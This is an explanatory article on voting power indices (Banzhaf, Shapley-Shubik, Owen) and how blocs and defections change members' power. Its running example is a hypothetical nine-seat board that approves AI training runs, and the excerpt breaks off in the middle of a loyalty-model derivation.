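# Voting power on oversight boards whose blocs do not always vote together

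## What does a voting power index measure?

A voting power index is a number that estimates how often one member of a voting body can decide the result, given only the body's voting rule. Researchers usually apply these indices to the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union, the United Nations Security Council and the International Monetary Fund. The two main indices are what most writers now call the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index. Lionel Penrose published the idea behind the Banzhaf measure in 1946, but few people noticed, and the American jurist John Banzhaf worked it out independently in 1965. The Shapley-Shubik index came out of game theory in 1954.

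A voting power index measures the probability that a particular member's vote decides the result. Suppose a board of nine members decides whether an AI developer may start a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Developers, governments and public-interest organisations hold three seats each, every member has one vote, and five yes votes approve the run. A member's vote decides the result only if the other eight split four against four, so the index is the probability of that split. Computing it requires the voting rule, which is in the board's charter, and an assumption about how the other eight vote, which has to come from elsewhere. The two indices use different assumptions.

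Neither index, in its plain form, accounts for which members tend to vote together. On a real board, the three developer members might vote alike most of the time and split occasionally. Modified versions of the indices can account for this.

### Voting rules, quotas and weights

A voting rule, which game theorists call a simple voting game, specifies which sets of members pass a proposal by voting yes. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) require the rule to meet three conditions: a unanimous yes passes the proposal, a unanimous no defeats it, and additional yes votes never defeat a proposal that would otherwise pass. Members can only vote yes or no, since allowing abstention requires a more complex model.

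The most common way to specify a rule is with weights and a quota. Each member's weight is the number of votes they have, and a proposal passes when the weights of the yes voters add up to at least the quota. The standard notation puts the quota first, so the nine-seat board is [5; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Some rules that don't mention weights can still be written this way. On the Security Council, nine of the fifteen members must vote yes and each of the five permanent members has a veto. Leaving abstentions aside, Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, represents this as a quota of 39 with a weight of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each of the others. Other rules, such as the EU Council's current qualified majority rule, have no weighted form.

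A member's share of the votes is not a reliable measure of its power. In Napel's opening example, three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and none can do so alone, so the member with 15% is in the same position as the member with 48%.

A member can have votes but no power. From 1958, the six founding members of what became the EU used a voting rule with a quota of 12. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the yes votes from the other five totaled exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. As Felsenthal and Machover note, Luxembourg's vote could not affect any outcome until the rule changed in 1973.

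### The Banzhaf measure

Call a member *decisive* if changing that member's vote, with all other votes fixed, would change the outcome. The Banzhaf measure is the probability of being decisive when every other member votes yes or no independently with probability one half. With n members, the other n − 1 can divide into yes and no voters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally likely ways, so for member i

Banzhaf measure of i = (number of sets of other yes voters in which i is decisive) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

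The *normalised* Banzhaf index divides each member's measure by the sum over all members, so that the results add up to 1.

A common example in this literature is [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], with four members A, B, C and D. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2018) works through it by listing every possible set of yes voters. A shorter method is to take each member in turn and find which of the eight sets formed from the other three have fewer than 6 votes but reach 6 once that member joins. D has one vote, so the others must hold exactly 5, which only B and C together do. A has four votes, so the others must hold between 2 and 5.

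| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Other yes voters when the member is decisive | Banzhaf measure | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40% | B; C; B and C; B and D; C and D | 5/8 | 5/12 (41.7%) |
| B | 3 | 30% | A; A and D; C and D | 3/8 | 1/4 (25%) |
| C | 2 | 20% | A; A and D; B and D | 3/8 | 1/4 (25%) |
| D | 1 | 10% | B and C | 1/8 | 1/12 (8.3%) |

B's third vote is worth nothing: C does exactly as well with two. C has twice as many votes as D and three times the power. (Zwillinger also gives A the figure 5/16. That is the chance that A is decisive and votes yes, which is half the Banzhaf measure.)

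On the nine-seat board, a member is decisive when exactly four of the other eight vote yes. Those eight can vote in 2⁸ = 256 ways, 70 of which have exactly four yes votes, so each member has a Banzhaf measure of 70/256, or 0.273. Each member can expect to decide just over one vote in four.

The nine measures add up to 2.46, which is more than 1 because several members can be decisive in the same vote. When a proposal passes five to four, each of the five yes voters could have defeated it by voting no. For the same reason, adding the measures of three members does not give their combined power.

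Penrose started from success, the probability that a member ends up on the prevailing side. Under independent voting, success equals one half plus half the Banzhaf measure, so a member of the nine-seat board is on the prevailing side 63.7% of the time. Luxembourg in 1958 had a Banzhaf measure of zero and was on the prevailing side half the time by luck alone, which the measure is meant to exclude. Felsenthal and Machover also describe the measure as a price. Suppose a company will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the members. If one member offers to sell control of their vote, the company should pay any price below that member's Banzhaf measure in millions of pounds, which is about £273,000 on the nine-seat board.

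### The Shapley-Shubik index

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, took their method from game theory. Members join the yes side one at a time in some order, and the pivot is the member who turns a losing set into a winning one. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which he or she is the pivot. Every order has exactly one pivot, so the indices of all members add up to 1.

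A formula saves writing out the orders. Take a set of s other members in which member i is decisive. Those s members can come before i in s! different orders (s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s, and 0! is 1), and the remaining n − s − 1 members can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. Out of n! orders altogether, then,

Shapley-Shubik index of i = the sum of s! (n − s − 1)! / n! over all sets in which i is decisive.

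The sets are the same as in the Banzhaf calculation, which gives every set the same weight, but here the weight depends on the set's size.

In [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], all the sets in the table have one or two members. The Shapley-Shubik weight is 1! × 2!/4! = 1/12 for s = 1 and 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12 for s = 2. A is decisive in five sets and scores 5/12, B and C score 3/12 each, and D scores 1/12. These scores match the normalised Banzhaf figures because every set here has the same weight. With five members, the weight is 1/20 for a set of one or three and 1/30 for a set of two, so the indices can differ. In Napel's example, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the largest member is decisive in eleven sets, five of size one or three and six of size two. It therefore scores 5/20 + 6/30 = 9/20, or 45%, on the Shapley-Shubik index and 11/25, or 44%, on the normalised Banzhaf index. Both indices give the second member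 20%. Each small member gets 11.7% on Shapley-Shubik and 12% on normalised Banzhaf. The differences are small here, and under any weighted rule the two indices never rank two members in opposite orders.

Each member of the nine-seat board has an index of 1/9, by symmetry. The formula gives the same value, since there are 70 sets of four other members, each with weight 4! × 4!/9!, and the weights add up to 1/9.

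The story of members joining in a queue describes a vote poorly if taken literally. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, observes that voting may be secret or simultaneous, and that some members may never support the proposal. In Napel's more plausible reading, members line up in order of enthusiasm for a proposal whose details are still open. The pivot is the least enthusiastic member whose vote the proposal needs, so its supporters have to win that member over with concessions. Suppose the board is negotiating how strict the safety conditions on a training run should be, and each member prefers some point on a scale from lax to strict. Under majority rule, the pivot is the member in the middle, and a member's Shapley-Shubik index is the chance of being in that position.

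### What each index assumes about how votes are related

The two indices appear to count the same sets in different ways. Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, showed that each is also the probability that a member is decisive, and that the two differ in how the members' votes are related. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, restate his two theorems. Let each member i vote yes with probability pᵢ.

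Under the independence assumption, each pᵢ is drawn separately and at random from the interval between 0 and 1. The probability that a member is decisive then equals the Banzhaf measure.

Under the homogeneity assumption, every member votes yes with the same probability p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that a member is decisive then equals that member's Shapley-Shubik index.

The first result holds because each member's probability of approving the proposal is drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. The average probability is one half, so each member's vote is equivalent to a fair coin toss. In the second model, p stands for how acceptable the proposal is to everybody. Almost any member would approve a proposal with p near 1, almost none would approve one with p near 0, and proposals with p around one half are contested.

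On the nine-seat board, the chance that exactly four of the other eight members vote yes, for a given p, is 70 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁴. At p = 0.5 this is 0.273, the Banzhaf measure. It falls to 0.136 at p = 0.7 and to below 0.005 at p = 0.9, because one vote rarely changes the outcome when everyone is very likely to approve. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/9. This is because, if p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the number of yes votes among the other eight is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and a member is decisive at only one of these nine totals.

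So the Shapley-Shubik index assumes a good deal of agreement between members. Any two members of the board vote the same way two thirds of the time under homogeneity, a correlation of 1/3 between their votes, compared with half the time under independence. Under independence, 49% of the board's decisions are five to four, in either direction, and fewer than one in 200 are unanimous, whereas under homogeneity each kind of result makes up 20%.

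Which assumption is better depends on the body. Petróczy and Csató use the Shapley-Shubik index for the EU Council because, in their opinion, support for a bill from some countries makes support from others more likely. That seems right, but the index assumes more than that. Leech, in *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, finds that it needs stronger conditions than the Banzhaf measure does, because all members' probabilities must come from one common uniform distribution. The Banzhaf result holds for any independent draws that average one half, since only the average enters the calculation. If the shared p on the nine-seat board were usually close to 0.9, members would still vote alike, but 1/9 would greatly overstate how often any of them was decisive.

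Both models also treat every pair of members the same way, so a developer member is as likely to agree with a public-interest member as with another developer. Someone who expects members of each of the board's three groups to tend to vote together needs a model between these two, with a separate shared probability for each group.

### Influence over the outcome and a share of a prize

The difference between 0.273 and 1/9 also arises because people mean different things by power. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish *influence*, a member's potential effect on whether a proposal passes, from a *prize*, a member's expected share of a fixed reward that the winning side divides among itself. They assign the Banzhaf measure to influence and the Shapley-Shubik index to the prize. The index derives from the Shapley value, which also concerns a prize because it estimates what each player in a bargaining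 game can expect to receive.

In one test case, three members have one vote each. By symmetry, each can expect a third of any prize under either majority rule or unanimity. But each member's influence, as given by the Banzhaf measure, falls from 1/2 under majority rule to 1/4 under unanimity. The expected shares don't show this difference.

The same calculation for the nine-seat board, with independent voting, shows how large the effect can be. It also uses a refinement by the sociologist James Coleman, who in 1971 split influence into the power to prevent action (the chance of being decisive, given that the proposal passed) and the power to initiate action (the same chance, given that the proposal failed).

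| Quota | Chance that a proposal passes | Banzhaf measure | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.111 |
| 7 | 9.0% | 0.109 | 0.609 | 0.060 | 0.111 |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.111 |

At a quota of 7, a member could have stopped 61% of approvals by changing their vote, but could have reversed only 6% of refusals. The first figure may matter far more on a board whose job is to stop unsafe training runs, and neither the Banzhaf measure alone nor the Shapley-Shubik index gives that figure.

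Coleman objected to the idea of a prize because most collective decisions have no spoils to divide. A committee decides whether to do something, and the consequences fall on everybody, however each member voted. This describes the nine-seat board well, since the yes voters do not divide the permission for a training run among themselves, and the people who bear the risks are mostly not on the board. The Banzhaf measure is therefore the natural choice for a plain yes-or-no vote on a finished application.

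The Shapley-Shubik index does not depend on there being a prize, though. Napel interprets it in terms of bargaining over conditions, which requires no prize, and Haimanko derives it from axioms that do not require the members' power to sum to 1. The central idea is that a member's power should equal the average of that member's power in the smaller games formed by removing each member in turn. If one member of the nine-seat board is removed and the quota stays at 5, the remaining eight each have an index of 1/8. Any given member is present in eight of the nine smaller games and has no power in the other, so the average is 8/9 × 1/8 = 1/9, the same as on the full board. The Banzhaf measure fails this test because its average is 0.243 instead of 0.273. Haimanko shows that only the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies a weak form of the requirement together with two standard axioms. This weakens the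 case for confining the index to prizes, but the index still stays at 0.111 in the last column of the table while the board goes from approving half of the proposals before it to approving almost none.

### Measuring power before anyone has voted

Everything so far concerns *a priori* voting power, which depends only on the voting rule. Members' real influence also depends on what they want, how well they argue and whom they can pressure. Napel concedes that a priori power may not help much in predicting a particular vote.

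Before a board has met, its members' power can be computed only from its voting rule, which is also the part that its founders control. Shapley and Shubik warned such founders that a voting system can hide a bias in the distribution of power that its designers neither intended nor suspected, and Luxembourg's seat soon became an example. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful and is not meant to. They add that a priori figures serve as a baseline, because once a board has a voting record, the difference between a member's actual influence and the a priori figure shows how much comes from preferences and alliances.

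Felsenthal and Machover justify the coin tosses by the principle of insufficient reason, which says that without any information one should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The economist Max Albert objects that critics demolished this principle long ago. Felsenthal and Machover reply, fairly, that its paradoxes arise with infinitely many possibilities, whereas a board of nine can divide in only 512 ways. But the principle does not settle which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Someone equally ignorant might choose the ten possible totals of yes votes, from 0 to 9, and would then arrive at the Shapley-Shubik index. Felsenthal and Machover argue, reasonably but not conclusively, for the 512 divisions because these are the indivisible events and the totals only group them.

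Their remaining argument is that a priori power is also the best available estimate of actual power in the long run, because nobody can foresee which issues will come up or who will side with whom. This argument has some force for the EU Council, which votes on a wide range of subjects, but less for a board that votes on one kind of question and reserves its seats by group. A charter that gives three seats each to developers, governments and public-interest organisations already contains a forecast of who will agree with whom, and a calculation that treats all nine members as independent ignores that forecast.

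## What happens to power when members vote as a bloc?

The simplest way to include the three groups in a calculation is to assume that one of them always votes together. Suppose the three developer members of the nine-seat board always vote the same way, while the other six vote independently. The developers are then a solid *bloc* that acts as one voter with three votes, and the rule changes from nine single votes to [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], which has seven voters.

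The bloc is decisive when two, three or four of the six *outsiders* (the members who belong to no bloc) vote yes. With fewer than two, the bloc's three votes cannot bring the total to the five needed to pass a proposal, and with five or more, the proposal passes without the bloc. The outsiders can vote in 64 ways, of which 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 have two, three or four yes votes, so the bloc's Banzhaf measure is 50/64 = 0.781.

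An outsider is decisive when exactly four of the other votes are yes. This requires one yes vote from the five other outsiders if the bloc votes yes, and four if the bloc votes no. Each can happen in 5 ways, so the outsider is decisive in 10 of the 64 cases, and its measure falls from 0.273 to 0.156.

The Shapley-Shubik index moves in the same direction. The bloc is equally likely to take any of the seven places in the queue and is pivotal in the third, fourth and fifth, so its index is 3/7, or 0.429. When the three developers voted separately, their combined index was 3/9, or 0.333. Each outsider's index falls from 0.111 to 2/21, or 0.095.

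### From the bloc's power to a member's power

How much power one developer has depends on how the bloc settles its *line*, the position it asks its members to vote for. Suppose the three developers vote in a caucus before each board meeting and then all follow the majority. One developer's opinion then changes the board's decision only if the other two disagree with each other, so that the third settles the line, and the bloc's three votes are decisive on the board. The first event has probability 1/2 and the second 0.781, so a developer's measure is 1/2 × 0.781 = 0.391.

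Game theorists call this arrangement a composite game because the result of one vote becomes an input to another. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, prove that the multiplication is correct for the Banzhaf measure, whatever rules the board and the bloc use. Whether a developer decides the bloc's position depends only on the developers' opinions, and whether the bloc is decisive depends only on the outsiders' votes. When everyone votes independently, these two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

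Each developer therefore gains from the bloc, rising from 0.273 to 0.391. Yet the bloc's own measure, 0.781, is less than the sum of the three separate measures, 0.820, so comparing those totals would wrongly suggest that the developers had lost. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made a similar mistake in 1999 about a hypothetical bloc of Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece in the EU Council, which then had 15 members. The four countries' combined share of the normalised Banzhaf index would fall from 0.322 to 0.247, and Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever choose that. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the bloc's absolute measure would be 0.356, and if it decided its position by a majority of three out of four, each country would have 3/8 of that, or 0.133. Italy, one of the most powerful members of the Council, has only 0.113 on its own.

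The totals can also mislead in the other direction. A bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have had a measure of 0.1975, slightly more than 0.1951, the sum of their separate measures. But to leave no member worse off, the bloc's internal voting rule would have to give Germany a measure of at least 0.57, the Netherlands 0.30 and Luxembourg 0.12, and no voting rule for three members meets all three minimums.

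These tests apply to blocs that form by agreement. A bloc can also form by *annexation*, when one member takes over the votes of others, as a shareholder does by buying shares. If one developer bought the other two companies and instructed their board members, it would have the whole 0.781 to itself. Combining two members' votes always adds their measures exactly, so the first purchase brings the buyer to 0.273 + 0.273 = 0.547. The remaining developer then faces a bloc with two votes, which lowers that developer's measure to 0.234. The second purchase brings the buyer to 0.547 + 0.234 = 0.781.

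A member who annexes another's votes cannot lose power, but a voluntary bloc has to benefit every partner. Felsenthal and Machover call a bloc *expedient* if some internal voting rule gives each partner more power than before. A bloc of two is never expedient, because its power is only the sum of the partners' original powers, and any internal rule gives each partner half of that sum or gives one partner all of it. If three equally powerful members decide the bloc's vote by majority, none of them loses power, and all of them gain if the third would still have some power after the other two combined.

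A bloc's internal rule makes a large difference to its members' power. If the developers' bloc voted yes only when all three agreed, a developer would decide the bloc's line only when both colleagues were in favour, which has probability 1/4. The developer's measure would then be 0.195, less than the 0.273 without any bloc.

### The best size for a bloc

Each new member adds to a bloc's power but reduces the other members' control over how the bloc votes. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) measures this trade-off in a hypothetical legislature of 100 members that needs 51 votes to pass a proposal. One bloc grows from 2 members to 50 and decides how to vote by internal majority, while everyone else votes independently.

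Without a bloc, each member of this legislature has a voting power of about 0.08. In a bloc of 13, each member's power is 0.188, the highest for any bloc size. A member of that bloc decides its position 23% of the time, and the bloc decides the legislature's vote about 83% of the time. Beyond 13 members, the bloc continues to gain power, but too slowly to offset each member's shrinking influence within it. Independent members lose almost all their power once the bloc has more than about 20 members, even though the bloc is still 30 votes short of a majority.

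Odd-sized blocs give their members more power than even-sized ones. A member of a five-member bloc has the same 3/8 probability of deciding how the bloc votes as a member of a four-member bloc, but the fifth vote makes the bloc stronger on the board.

When the legislature contains a second bloc, the best size for the first one increases and its members gain less power. Against an opposing bloc of 10, the best size is 21 and a member's measure of power is 0.160. Against a bloc of 40, the best size is 49 and the measure is 0.114. Two large blocs of similar size often cancel each other out, which leaves the decision to the independents. If one bloc has 40 members and the other grows large enough to rival it, an independent has more power than a member of either bloc.

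Leech and Leech also looked at which way members would move if they wanted more power. Two blocs of equal size would both attract members if they had fewer than 33 each, and both lose members if they had more. But as soon as one bloc is larger, the incentives favour it, and it tends to grow at the other's expense. Leech and Leech calculated only these incentives, not whether a bloc would accept new members.

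### Why dividing the bloc's index by its members goes wrong

Leech and Leech use only the Banzhaf measure. The obvious equivalent for the Shapley-Shubik index is to divide the bloc's index by its number of members, as William Riker did in a 1959 study of French deputies. On the nine-seat board, this gives each developer 3/7 ÷ 3 = 0.143.

Leech and Leech reject this figure as a measure of a member's power through the bloc. They cite the game theorist Guillermo Owen's calculations for the US Electoral College, where each state's voters act as a bloc. Dividing each state's index by its population makes an Alaskan about four times as powerful as a Californian, but when Owen computed the index for individual citizens directly, the Californian had twice the Alaskan's power.

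On the nine-seat board, a developer matters only when the other two developers disagree and the six outsiders are closely divided. Both are more likely when p, the shared probability of voting yes used in the Shapley-Shubik index, is near one half, so they tend to happen on the same proposals. Multiplying their average probabilities, 1/3 and 3/7, therefore gives a figure that is too low, 0.143. Multiplying the probabilities at each value of p and then averaging the results gives each developer's correct index, 23/126, or 0.183.

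Leech and Leech acknowledge that a correct version of the index for bloc members exists, but they avoid it for two reasons. They share Coleman's objection to treating a vote as bargaining over a prize, and they cite Dennis Leech's earlier finding that the index gives implausible values for large shareholders, whose real control over companies is fairly well known.

### What the bloc costs everyone else

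Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also uses a nine-member committee with a quota of 5. The table gives his four cases and adds one with two blocs of three, calculated in the same way. Each bloc decides its position by majority.

| Blocs on the committee | Bloc member's measure | Outsider's measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
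| One of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Two of three | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Three of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

Average voting power is lower in every arrangement with blocs than in the one without. Gelman explains this through success, a member's chance of getting the outcome they favour. Under independent voting, success rises in step with the Banzhaf measure, so average power is highest under the rule that satisfies the most members. That rule is simple majority without blocs, which always sides with the larger number. A bloc can reverse the result. Suppose two of the three developers and two outsiders favour a training run, and the other five members oppose it. The third developer votes with the bloc, and the run passes by five votes to four although most of the board opposes it.

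Gelman describes forming blocs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group gains by forming one but all end up worse off when every group does. Once the developers have a bloc, the government members can raise their measure from 0.156 to 0.250 by forming another, which also cuts each developer's from 0.391 to 0.250. The nine-seat board departs from his account at the last step, because the public-interest members already have 0.250 without forming a bloc, and a third bloc would gain them nothing. If all the blocs then merged into one caucus of nine, simple majority rule would return, and so would the incentive to form the first bloc. Gelman conjectures that blocs are unstable for this reason, even when nobody's preferences change. For a single bloc in a large assembly of n members, he finds the best size is about 1.4 times the square root of n. With n = 100 that is 14, close to the 13 that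 Leech and Leech found.

His result about averages holds only for simple majority rule. If the board raises its quota to 7, an outsider is decisive when the bloc and exactly three of the other five outsiders vote yes. This happens in 10 of 64 cases, again 0.156, compared with 0.109 without the bloc. A developer's measure through the caucus also rises, from 0.109 to 0.172. Three votes that always move together make lopsided totals more common, so approvals rise from 9.0% of proposals to 17.2%, and the total is more often close enough to 7 for one vote to matter. Felsenthal and Machover note that a bloc can increase other members' influence in this way, though it seems paradoxical.

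The outsiders' gain is of little use on a board whose job is to stop unsafe training runs. By Coleman's measures, an outsider's power to initiate action rises from 0.060 to 0.094, but the power to prevent action falls from 0.609 to 0.455. The bloc can stop every approval, since approval takes seven votes and there are only six outsiders.

The bloc's internal rule affects outsiders here too. If the developers voted yes only when all three agreed, they would vote yes one time in eight, and an outsider's measure would be 0.039 instead of 0.156.

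### When members care about the result

The developers' gain at quota 5 depends on their disagreeing with each other half the time. Members of an industry group probably agree more than half the time, and then a single vote seldom decides the caucus's position. Using an approximation, Gelman finds that three members with equal votes all gain power from forming a bloc if each one's probability of voting yes is between 0.21 and 0.79. A large group of like-minded members gains no power from forming one.

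Suppose each developer favours 90% of applications and the outsiders are still evenly divided. A developer is decisive 24.8% of the time when voting separately but only 14.1% of the time when voting through the caucus, because the other two developers disagree on fewer than one application in five. By this measure, developers are worse off in the bloc. Yet each developer gets the result it wants slightly more often with the bloc, 82.0% of the time compared with 79.9%, because the bloc adds the votes of developers who would have dissented.

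A member who cares about results would therefore join a bloc, and Eguia (2006), in *Voting Blocs, Coalitions and Parties*, assumes that members do. In his first example, five members decide by simple majority, and each is equally likely to be for or against. Each member gets the preferred outcome with probability 11/16. If three of them form a bloc, the probability rises to 12/16 for each of the three and falls to 8/16 for each of the other two. His approach agrees with the power indices under even odds but diverges from them once members lean for or against.

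In another of Eguia's examples, three members of a seven-member assembly favour a proposal with probability 1/4 each and the other four with probability 3/4. Suppose the three sceptics form one bloc and three of the four supporters form another. The remaining supporter gets the preferred outcome 85.4% of the time by staying out, because the two blocs often oppose each other and leave that member with the deciding vote. Joining the supporters' bloc would reduce this to 77.8%, although the bloc's members would like the extra vote. Eguia also studies a nine-member assembly whose members are spread evenly across the political spectrum. The only stable arrangements have a bloc on each side and a few independents in the middle. When he applied the model to 419 divided decisions of the US Supreme Court between 1995 and 2004, it predicted two blocs of three justices. This prediction is about which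 blocs would benefit the justices and doesn't establish that they formed them.

Eguia's largest example shows why members leave a bloc. A house of 100 needs 51 votes to pass a bill. Fifty liberals support every bill and 20 conservatives oppose every bill. Each of the 30 moderates favours a third of the bills, and exactly ten moderates favour each bill. Without blocs, every bill passes by 60 votes to 40. Suppose the moderates and ten of the conservatives form a bloc of 40. Its members oppose each bill by 30 to 10, so all 40 vote no and every bill fails with 50 votes. Most of the bloc is better off, but a moderate who leaves can give the bills she likes their 51st vote. The bills she dislikes still fail, so every moderate has a reason to leave.

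Eguia's remedy is to make the bloc vote together only when at least three quarters of its members agree. As long as all the moderates stay, 30 of the 40 members oppose each bill, so the whole bloc votes against it. If one moderate leaves, only 29 of the remaining 39 will oppose a bill that she also opposes. That is just under three quarters, so the bloc's members vote freely and the bill passes. Each moderate therefore has a reason to stay. Eguia proves more generally that if a bloc leans to one side, its stability depends on the member who leans that way least. In a developers' bloc that usually favours approval, this would be the developer most sceptical of training runs.

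### Letting a bloc's own members break away

So far, developers have either voted with their bloc or left it. In 1977, Owen proposed an index that keeps the groups, which he called a priori unions, but lets members of one group act separately. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) describes two levels of bargaining in his model. The unions first bargain with each other as wholes. The members of each union then bargain over its share, and some can point to what they could achieve with the other unions if their colleagues refused to join.

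*Owen's index* modifies the Shapley-Shubik queue by keeping only the orders in which each bloc's members stand next to each other. As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) puts it, other blocs join "all or nothing" and the members of one's own bloc join one at a time. Let m be the number of blocs, counting each outsider as a bloc of one, and let s be the number of members in one's own bloc. If a member is decisive after r whole blocs and t colleagues have joined, that case has the weight

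[r! (m − r − 1)! / m!] × [t! (s − t − 1)! / s!],

and the index is the sum of these weights over all cases in which the member is decisive.

On the nine-seat board, the three developers stand together in the voting order, with anywhere from zero to six outsiders ahead of them. The pivot, who casts the fifth yes vote, is the third developer in line if two outsiders are ahead, the second if three are, and the first if four are. A developer is the pivot in 3/7 of the orders, and each of the three is the pivot equally often, so a developer's index is 1/7, or 0.143.

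This is the figure that Leech and Leech reject. *Banzhaf-Coleman and Shapley-Shubik indices in games with a coalition structure* (Ekes, 2011) explains the match by showing that when members have equal votes, a member's Owen index is the bloc's Shapley-Shubik index divided by the number of members. This division is therefore correct when members join together but vote separately. If the group instead takes a majority vote and then acts as one, the correct figure is 0.183.

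Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues point out that in Owen's model, part of one union can never join with part of another. If the governments also have a bloc, the index includes cases where one developer sides with all three government members, but not cases where one developer and one government member both leave their blocs and vote together. That could easily happen on a board where each group has its own doubters.

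Owen published a Banzhaf version in 1981, now known as the *Banzhaf-Owen index*. It is the share of all combinations of whole outside blocs and individual colleagues in which the member is decisive, with every combination equally likely. There are 2ᵐ⁺ˢ⁻² combinations. On the nine-seat board, m is 7 and s is 3, which makes 256, and a developer is decisive in 70 of them. The developer's index is therefore 0.273, the same as it was without a bloc.

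*On The Meaning Of Owen–Banzhaf Coalitional Value In Voting Situations* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2004) interprets the Owen–Banzhaf index in three ways as a probability of being decisive. In the simplest, the other blocs vote as units and everyone in the member's own bloc votes independently. *Two types of the Banzhaf-Coleman index in games with a priori unions* (Ekes, 2005) shows that the size of a member's own bloc therefore has no effect on the index, which changes only when other members form blocs. If the three government members always voted together, for example, a developer's index would fall to 0.156.

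Ekes recommends the composite calculation for parties that enforce discipline, because their members exercise their power through the party's internal vote. For members of a party that does not enforce discipline, she recommends the Banzhaf-Owen index, assuming that the other parties are disciplined. In the later paper, she adds that a party may impose discipline on some subjects and not on others, so the right model can change from one vote to the next.

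Ekes compared the two approaches in a 100-member body with two parties. When each party decided its vote by internal majority, a member had the most power in a party of 13 by the Banzhaf measure and in a party of 22 by the Shapley-Shubik index, with two members in the other party in both cases. Under Owen's version of the Shapley-Shubik index, a member had the most power in a party of 50, the largest allowed. She concludes that the results depend more on the model of the party than on the choice between Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik. She also finds that members of a disciplined party are always better off when their opponents lack discipline. The same holds on the nine-seat board, where a developer's power through the caucus is 0.391 if the government members vote independently and 0.250 if they form their own caucus.

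Discipline is a sensible criterion for counting a group as a bloc, and some boards' charters settle the question by requiring a group to vote as a unit. But the Banzhaf-Owen index treats the same group differently depending on whose power it measures. If all three groups count as blocs, a developer's index is calculated as if the developers vote freely and the governments vote as a bloc, and a government member's index as if the reverse were true. Each of the nine members then scores 0.250. If no group enforces discipline, all nine vote independently and the correct figure is 0.273. Ekes avoids this problem by treating the members of every undisciplined party as individuals when she measures the power of a disciplined one.

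A third possibility is that one developer breaks away while the other two still vote together. The defector is decisive if those two vote yes along with exactly two of the six outsiders, or if they vote no and exactly four outsiders vote yes. Each can happen in 15 ways, out of 128 in total, which gives 0.234. (Gelman's average for a board with one bloc of three is also 0.234, by coincidence.) With a quota of 5 and six independent outsiders, the same developer therefore has three different Banzhaf-type figures:

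| Calculation | Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, through the caucus | 0.391 | How often does a developer's vote in the caucus change the board's decision, if all three follow the majority? |
| Banzhaf-Owen | 0.273 | How often is a developer's vote on the board decisive, if all three developers vote freely? |
| Lone defector | 0.234 | How often is a developer's vote on the board decisive, if the other two still vote as one? |

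A developer that leaves the caucus loses voting power, as long as the developers are as likely to disagree as to agree. Its measure falls from 0.391 to 0.234 if the remaining two take instructions from the same source, such as a trade association. If they have only a majority rule, it falls to 0.273, because they cannot bind each other when they disagree. Eguia observes that a bloc of two is ineffective for this reason.

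The lone defector's measure also depends heavily on how the other groups vote. If the governments and the public-interest members each vote as a bloc, the defector faces three blocs with 3, 3 and 2 votes. Any two of them can pass a proposal without the defector, and no single bloc can pass one even with the defector's help, so the defector's measure is zero. If the six government and public-interest members voted independently instead, the defector's vote would decide almost one case in four.

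## How can a bloc that sometimes splits be modelled?

Members of a real bloc usually vote together, but occasionally one defects. The simplest model of this adds one number, *loyalty*, which is the probability c that a developer follows the bloc's line. The line is yes or no with equal probability, and each of the three developers follows it or not independently of the other two. If c = 1, the bloc is solid. If c = 1/2, the line has no effect on how a developer votes, so the developers vote independently.

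### Power in a bloc with defectors

If the line is yes, all three developers vote yes with probability c³ and all three vote no with probability (1 − c)³. If the line is no, these probabilities swap. Either way, the developers vote alike with probability c³ + (1 − c)³, which equals 1 − 3c(1 − c), and split two to one with probability 3c(1 − c).

An outsider on the nine-seat board is decisive when exactly four of the other eight members vote yes. If the developers vote alike, they supply three yes votes or none, so one or four of the other five outsiders must vote yes, and each of these can happen in 5 of 32 ways. If the developers split, they supply two yes votes or one, and the other outsiders must supply two or three, each of which can happen in 10 of 32 ways. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

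outsider's power = 5(1 + 3c(1 − c)) / 32.

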